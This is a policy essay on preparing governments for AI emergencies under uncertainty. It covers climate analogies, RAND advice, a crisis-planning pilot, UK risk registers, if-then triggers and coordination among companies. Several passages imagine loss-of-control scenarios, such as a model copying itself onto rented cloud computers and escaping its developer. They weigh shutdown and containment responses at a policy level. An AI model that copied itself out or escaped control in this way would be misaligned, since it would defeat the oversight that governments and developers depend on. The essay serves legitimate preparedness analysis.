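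Wide uncertainty is also a reason to wait if someone will soon resolve it. Suppose officials will learn in a year whether AI will cross the threshold in year two or year eight. If the safeguards take a year to build, officials can wait for the answer and still finish in time. But if the safeguards take five years, waiting raises the loss in the early case from 9 billion to 16 billion. If the two dates are equally likely, waiting is then worthwhile only if it saves more than 7 billion in the late case.

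Anyone who cites uncertainty as a reason to wait or to act therefore has to say how the losses grow and when the uncertainty is likely to shrink. For most AI thresholds, nobody has good figures for either. A theft of model weights may do most of its damage at once, while a wave of layoffs without income support probably does more damage the longer it lasts.

### What climate policy learned by waiting

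Governments faced a similar choice over climate change, and more precise estimates of warming came slowly. In 1979, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The UN's climate panel gave the same range as likely in 2013, and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 degrees only in 2021. A government that insisted on a much narrower estimate before acting would have waited about forty years while carbon dioxide kept building up.

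Countries agreed in the 1992 UN climate convention not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But the agreement did not specify how much a government should spend, and the countries that signed it disagreed about that for decades afterward.

Countries that waited to cut their emissions could do so for much less money, because solar panels became around 90% cheaper during the 2010s. But panels became cheaper largely because countries such as Germany had subsidised them while they were expensive, which helped manufacturers expand and improve their methods. If every government had waited, cheap panels would have arrived much later. AI auditing may be similar, since auditors will probably learn to do it well only by auditing real companies.

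Waiting is more dangerous with AI than with climate change. Warming takes decades and anyone can measure it, whereas an AI company may cross a threshold in private between legislative sessions. But AI rules are harder to design. A carbon tax makes sense whether the planet warms by two degrees or four, while a rule written for today's models may not suit the next kind. Climate scientists also agreed early on that more carbon dioxide would cause warming, but AI experts still dispute whether some of the worst dangers are real.

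In 2002, the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty about the climate at the centre of the debate, because voters would change their views if they came to believe that the science was settled. He acknowledged at the time that the scientific debate was closing against his side.

### Telling a reason from a pretext

Around the time of Newsom's veto, Transformer observed a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. Many of the people making them doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed SB 1047. Transformer accepted that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a biological weapon, but argued that people should hope never to see such evidence, because by then the disaster would have happened.

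The two sides were closer than they seemed. In a paper on evidence-based policy, prominent researchers had proposed listing possible developments, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, and choosing a response to each in advance. Transformer pointed out that this strongly resembles an if-then commitment, which people who expect no catastrophe can also accept. The publication wanted governments to require companies to write and keep such commitments, but to leave the details to the companies because nobody yet knew enough to set them in law. It said SB 1047 did exactly this. TheZvi also found it hard to see how Newsom could want companies to adopt safety protocols but reject a bill that mainly required them.

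Transformer proposes testing whether a call for more evidence is a pretext by asking which evidence would make the person act. Someone who is waiting for information should be able to name some, for instance a test result or a kind of incident. If no evidence would be enough, the person probably opposes the rule for other reasons.

A company may reasonably say that nobody knows whether its models are dangerous, but it is harder to believe that this is its real objection if it also fights incident reporting and outside audits, which would produce the evidence. OpenAI supported both audit laws. The Business Software Alliance opposed them, but its complaint about unfinished standards is legitimate. It could show that it wanted only a delay by saying which standards would be enough and how long it would wait for them.

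Newsom's mixed record does not show on its own whether he was really waiting for evidence. His veto message set no condition for acting, and a year later he signed a law that uses a computation threshold, although he had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models. The later law requires much less of companies, however, so a badly placed threshold does less harm. He also commissioned the expert report, signed a law that produces evidence, and changed his position when serious incidents occurred. Someone waiting for evidence would do these things, but so might a likely presidential candidate once voters had become alarmed.

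Uncertainty can also be a pretext for acting. Nobody can completely rule out that a new model is dangerous, so a government could use that argument to justify almost any restriction indefinitely. The legislature partly guarded against this in SB 53 by requiring a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and companies. If legislators create the power to cap AI that designs its successors, they could also specify what officials would have to observe before imposing a cap and what would require them to lift it.

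## Preparing a government without a date: a planning pilot and RAND's advice

California's proposed shutdown power will work only if officials know whom to call, what to order and how to check that a model has stopped. Any government that expects AI emergencies needs such practical preparation, and must decide what to prepare without knowing which emergency will come or when. Planners have a family of methods for these choices called *decision-making under deep uncertainty*, which includes the adaptive pathways of the Thames plan.

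### Testing plans against many futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls uncertainty deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to consequences. Analysts ordinarily start from a best estimate of the future and look for the plan that suits it. People then tend to argue about the estimate instead of the plan, or choose a plan that fails when the estimate turns out wrong.

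Lempert and colleagues start with a plan, run a computer model of it hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Planners then change the plan until it does tolerably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in a few.

A water agency in Southern California had a long-range plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested it in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than expected. The high costs came only when three things happened together: less rain fell, less of it sank into the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then kept the plan's early steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and correct the plan if the gap grew too large. That cut the expensive cases to about 30. Including some extra recycling and storage at the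 start cut them to 25. The agency chose this version, which even customers skeptical of climate change could support.

The labour ministry could test its own plans the same way. The table gives invented costs to the country, in billions, including the losses of people the plan fails to protect.

| Plan | Crossing in 2027 | Crossing in 2031 | No crossing before 2050 | Largest excess over the cheapest plan |
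|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full income scheme | 30 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Crude payments only | 15 | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Crude payments, plus the law and the register | 16 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The combined plan is never the cheapest, but it never costs more than 2 billion above the cheapest. Even if the minister rules out a crossing in 2027, she should prefer the full scheme to the combined plan only if she is more than 71% sure of a crossing in 2031. She should prefer the crude payments alone if she gives 2031 less than an 11% chance, and never if she gives it more than 20%. She still needs to estimate the probability, but a very rough estimate will often be enough.

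### A pilot for AI emergencies

In August 2026, a team of five in a summer programme on AI governance tried to apply this approach to AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability" to mean something a government can do in an emergency, rather than something a model can do. The team listed 65 of these response capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use.

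They chose their scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, because planners who list whatever comes to mind tend to list their current worries. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that US emergency planners adopted in the mid-2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities they drew from those scenarios toward terrorism.

The pilot covers four kinds of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, the team picked three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intends the harm, whether a few people or many have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts alone or needs a person's approval. The team looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers, and chose the more severe if several fitted. This produced a little under 30 scenarios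 across the four dangers.

For each pair of capability and scenario, the raters then answered three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for this capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They also rated from 1 to 3 how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do to others. A decision rule then calculates the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

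| Decision rule | What a capability must do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need and help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond the government's own money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, counted only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

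Suppose a model has copied itself onto rented computers, and the government can order cloud companies to shut those computers down. Raters think the order would end the crisis and that nothing else would, but that hospitals using the same companies would lose service for a day. They judge the danger catastrophic but not existential. The shutdown capability then passes the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules. It fails the do-no-harm rule because of the hospitals, and the worst-case rule because the scenario is not severe enough to count.

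Two forms of coordination, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination helped a little in almost every scenario but was rarely decisive. Mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use did so in 32%, more than any other capability.

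The raters thought a government would have to prepare all but one of the capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, and was 57% for concentration of power. It was 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do some of what is needed.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required a government to have 12 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each capability works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all 12 work together only 28% of the time. A government that builds only six may have gained almost nothing against these scenarios, however well those six score on their own.

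### Could a government act before agreeing on likelihoods?

These results rest on the team's own ratings of only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. The team calls the collection underpowered and considers the ranking tentative. When no government has tried something, such as containing an escaped model, a rating of its effectiveness is an informed guess. Rating the other 52 capabilities could also change the order.

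Mengesha and colleagues nonetheless argue that if the agreement between the rules holds up in a full study, a government could act before its members agree on how likely each danger is or how much risk to accept.

Some of that agreement comes from how the team wrote the rules. Four of the five are based on whether a capability helps "at least partly", so a capability that helps a little in many scenarios will tend to do well under all four. The fifth, which requires a decisive effect, produces a different ranking. The raters also assumed that whatever a capability hands over to was already in place. A high score for coordination may therefore depend on having something to coordinate, such as a working means of containment.

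The method assigns no probabilities, but it counts every scenario equally, so the choice of scenarios determines how much weight each kind of future gets, as the team acknowledge. They compared their library with five possible worlds that the UK government has sketched for 2030. Each scenario fits at least two of the worlds, but the library suits "Take-off" much better than "Slow Burn", in which most of the scenarios could not happen. An official who expects a slow burn could reasonably object that the choice of scenarios already assumes faster progress.

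The claim is strongest for cheap measures. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts officials already have with AI companies and allied regulators. If these measures cost 1 million a year and would save 1 billion in a crisis, they are worthwhile when the annual chance of a crisis is above 0.1%. Hardly anyone worried enough to attend the meeting would estimate a lower chance.

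Now suppose a system for containing escaped models costs 500 million a year and would prevent 20 billion of damage. It would break even if the chance of an emergency were 2.5% a year. That lies between Toby Ord's 4% for transformative AI and the 1.5% for AGI implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Neither figure is a forecast of emergencies, but people who disagree by that much would probably disagree about the containment system too. The pilot doesn't help settle that dispute, because it ranks priorities but doesn't set a budget. It also doesn't specify triggers for starting on the expensive items, an omission the team describe as a deliberate choice "and a real limit".

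### What the UK risk assessment leaves out

The team directs most of its criticism at the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, a classified ranking of dangers by likelihood and impact. They object that it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials consider extremely unlikely. A method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) confirms the second omission. Officials set a risk aside for later review if its worst plausible version has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years.

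The two-year criticism is partly out of date. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, a guide to the assessment's public version, officials have looked five years ahead at accidents and natural hazards since the 2023 edition. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that they still look only two years ahead at deliberate threats because these can change much more quickly. So the criticism still applies to terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, but an AI system that escapes by accident would presumably come under the five-year rule.

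Two years is shorter than many lead times. If a deliberate threat will first become likely in 2030, an assessment that looks two years ahead will first include it in 2028. A response that takes three years to build will then be ready in 2031, a year after the threat becomes likely.

Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts put AI catastrophes well above the likelihood floor, so the floor would exclude them only if officials rejected those forecasts. The government's classification of AI is a bigger obstacle. The register covers *acute* risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a *chronic* risk, one that gradually does damage over many years, and assesses it separately with 25 others in the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, Jarvis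 (2026), in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to this classification and to an AI risk register kept by the science department.

The government can reply that it does not need a separate plan for every cause. It keeps stockpiles and expert teams for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and it requires officials to consider how AI could make acute risks worse. This approach does not require a forecast, though its results in the Covid-19 pandemic were mixed. Officials had expected a plan for pandemic influenza to overlap considerably with plans for similar diseases, but Mengesha and colleagues say the preparations failed because they did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the virus.

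Preparing for consequences would help after a cyberattack on the power grid, whether a person or an AI launched it. It would help less against an AI model that is still copying itself, because responders would have to stop the model as well as restore power. The pilot's larger gap for loss of control supports this, if its ratings are roughly right.

### RAND: different evidence for different policies

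In a RAND review of AGI forecasts that also advises the US government, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on a date. Some investments are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a method nobody uses today. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if transformative AI arrives early, or waiting to see what happens to workers if it arrives late. Officials who adopt such a policy should say which timeline they are assuming and when they will check that assumption.

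The researchers prominently disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND text under their direction, and that they fact-checked and revised it. Relying on these companies' models is somewhat at odds with the researchers' recommendation that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Advocates of early preparation often argue that being unprepared is far worse than being prepared too soon. Sarma and colleagues partly agree, since early investment in testing and expertise will still have been useful if AGI comes late. However, they warn that the argument can justify almost any precaution, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Bad rules also do harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

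They then match each area of policy to its own kind of evidence.

| Policy area | What officials should respond to | What they should do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, even before the model's release | Secure access to the most advanced models and learn to test them |
| Innovation | No particular event, since support should be continuous | Fund research, training and computing steadily |
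| Jobs and incomes | Observed effects, such as lost jobs and falling wages | Set aside money and build the systems for helping people |

This division fits the dangers quite well, since layoffs may come long after the capability that causes them. For security, Sarma and colleagues would plan for the earlier plausible dates, because lacking tests when they are needed is worse than building them too soon.

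The last row is close to the labour ministry's staged plan, because unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. Sarma and colleagues add that displacement could be so sudden that retraining would not help, because there might be no comparable jobs to train for. The ministry should therefore design the insurance to pay people for longer than an ordinary spell of unemployment.

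"Useful on any timeline" is also a slight overstatement. A testing institute that takes four years to staff would be useful in 2035 or 2050, but not in 2028. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right, and advise starting with whatever officials can finish quickly.

### Should a government's response be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues advise caution about turning these kinds of evidence into tripwires, where a stated response follows automatically when AI passes a threshold. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts argue about their significance once AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances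 nobody can foresee. They would instead use indicators to organise a continuing assessment.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) gives public bodies the opposite advice. When officials are very uncertain, they should agree on if-then triggers beforehand. If a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears, stricter access controls, independent review or suspension should "activate automatically". Xavier has not tested this framework.

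Supporters of if-then rules read the history differently from RAND. No government had promised to act when a model passed a bar exam, so supporters see the inaction that followed as a reason to set responses in advance. That is a fair reply, but the exam is weak evidence for either side, because a model that passes it does not obviously endanger anyone and doing nothing may have been the right policy.

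The companies' if-then commitments are a better test, and the results are mixed. OpenAI acted on its rule for Astra when many of the safeguards were ready and the delay was short. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when keeping it might have meant stopping for years. A response fixed in advance seems to hold if its consequences are still acceptable when the condition is met. A law would be harder to drop than a company policy, but legislators could still repeal it.

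One of RAND's own examples shows why it is right to worry about specifying thresholds. Sarma and colleagues are cautious about tripwires, but they still want explicit triggers for reassessing a strategy. One trigger is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. According to Anthropic's index for August, AI did at least large pieces of the task in over 90% of the company's research work but led only 26% of it. Depending on what "substantially" means, Anthropic had either easily passed the trigger or was about halfway to it.

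This ambiguity wastes some officials' time if the trigger only starts a review, but it could cost billions if the trigger stops all training. Suppose a trigger is right 30% of the time, and a two-month review would show whether the danger is real. If waiting for the review costs 2 billion when the danger is real, responding at once saves 600 million on average. If a false alarm costs 500 million, the expected waste is 70% of that, or 350 million, so the response should be automatic. If the response is an order to stop all advanced training and a false alarm costs 5 billion, the expected waste is 3.5 billion, so officials should review first.

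Xavier and RAND may also have different responses in mind. Xavier writes mainly for courts, ministries and agencies that use AI in their own work. A court that suspends its drafting software because of a false alarm can switch it back on the following week. RAND is advising on national strategy, where mistakes are much harder to undo.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by making the review automatic and setting a deadline for it. When the trigger goes off, a named official would have, say, two weeks to either apply the prepared measure or publish reasons for not doing so. The official could still decline to act on a false alarm, but could not leave the matter undecided, as happened after the earlier milestones.

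### Companies with triggers but no shared plan

Even if every company and government had good triggers, their responses might not be coordinated. In an earlier paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the pilot's lead author, Mengesha (2026), finds that the companies' policies contain clear internal triggers but no shared plan for what happens if prevention fails. For example, a model might escape its developer but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was. The developer, the cloud companies and the government would then be discussing what to do for the first time, in the middle of the crisis.

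Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they did not know how much was needed to avoid a disaster. Suppose ten companies must spend 100 million between them on safety, or each will lose 50 million. If nine have paid 10 million each, the tenth gains 40 million by paying its share. If the sum needed is instead equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150 million, an extra million raises the chance of safety by at most one percentage point. That is worth at most half a million to the company that pays, so no company has a reason to pay, even though the extra million could be worth 5 million to all ten together.

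Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. The authority would keep a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers would look for gaps and for plans that interfere with each other. The filings could stay confidential. Each participant would learn from them what the others intended to do about the danger, but not where the danger begins.

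Companies may keep such plans vague because a clear one limits their freedom and may help competitors. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to government contracts or public computing, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act on their own trigger. A company could still file an impressive plan that it had no means of carrying out, so even the smallest version of the registry includes regular exercises in which participants would have to show what they can do.
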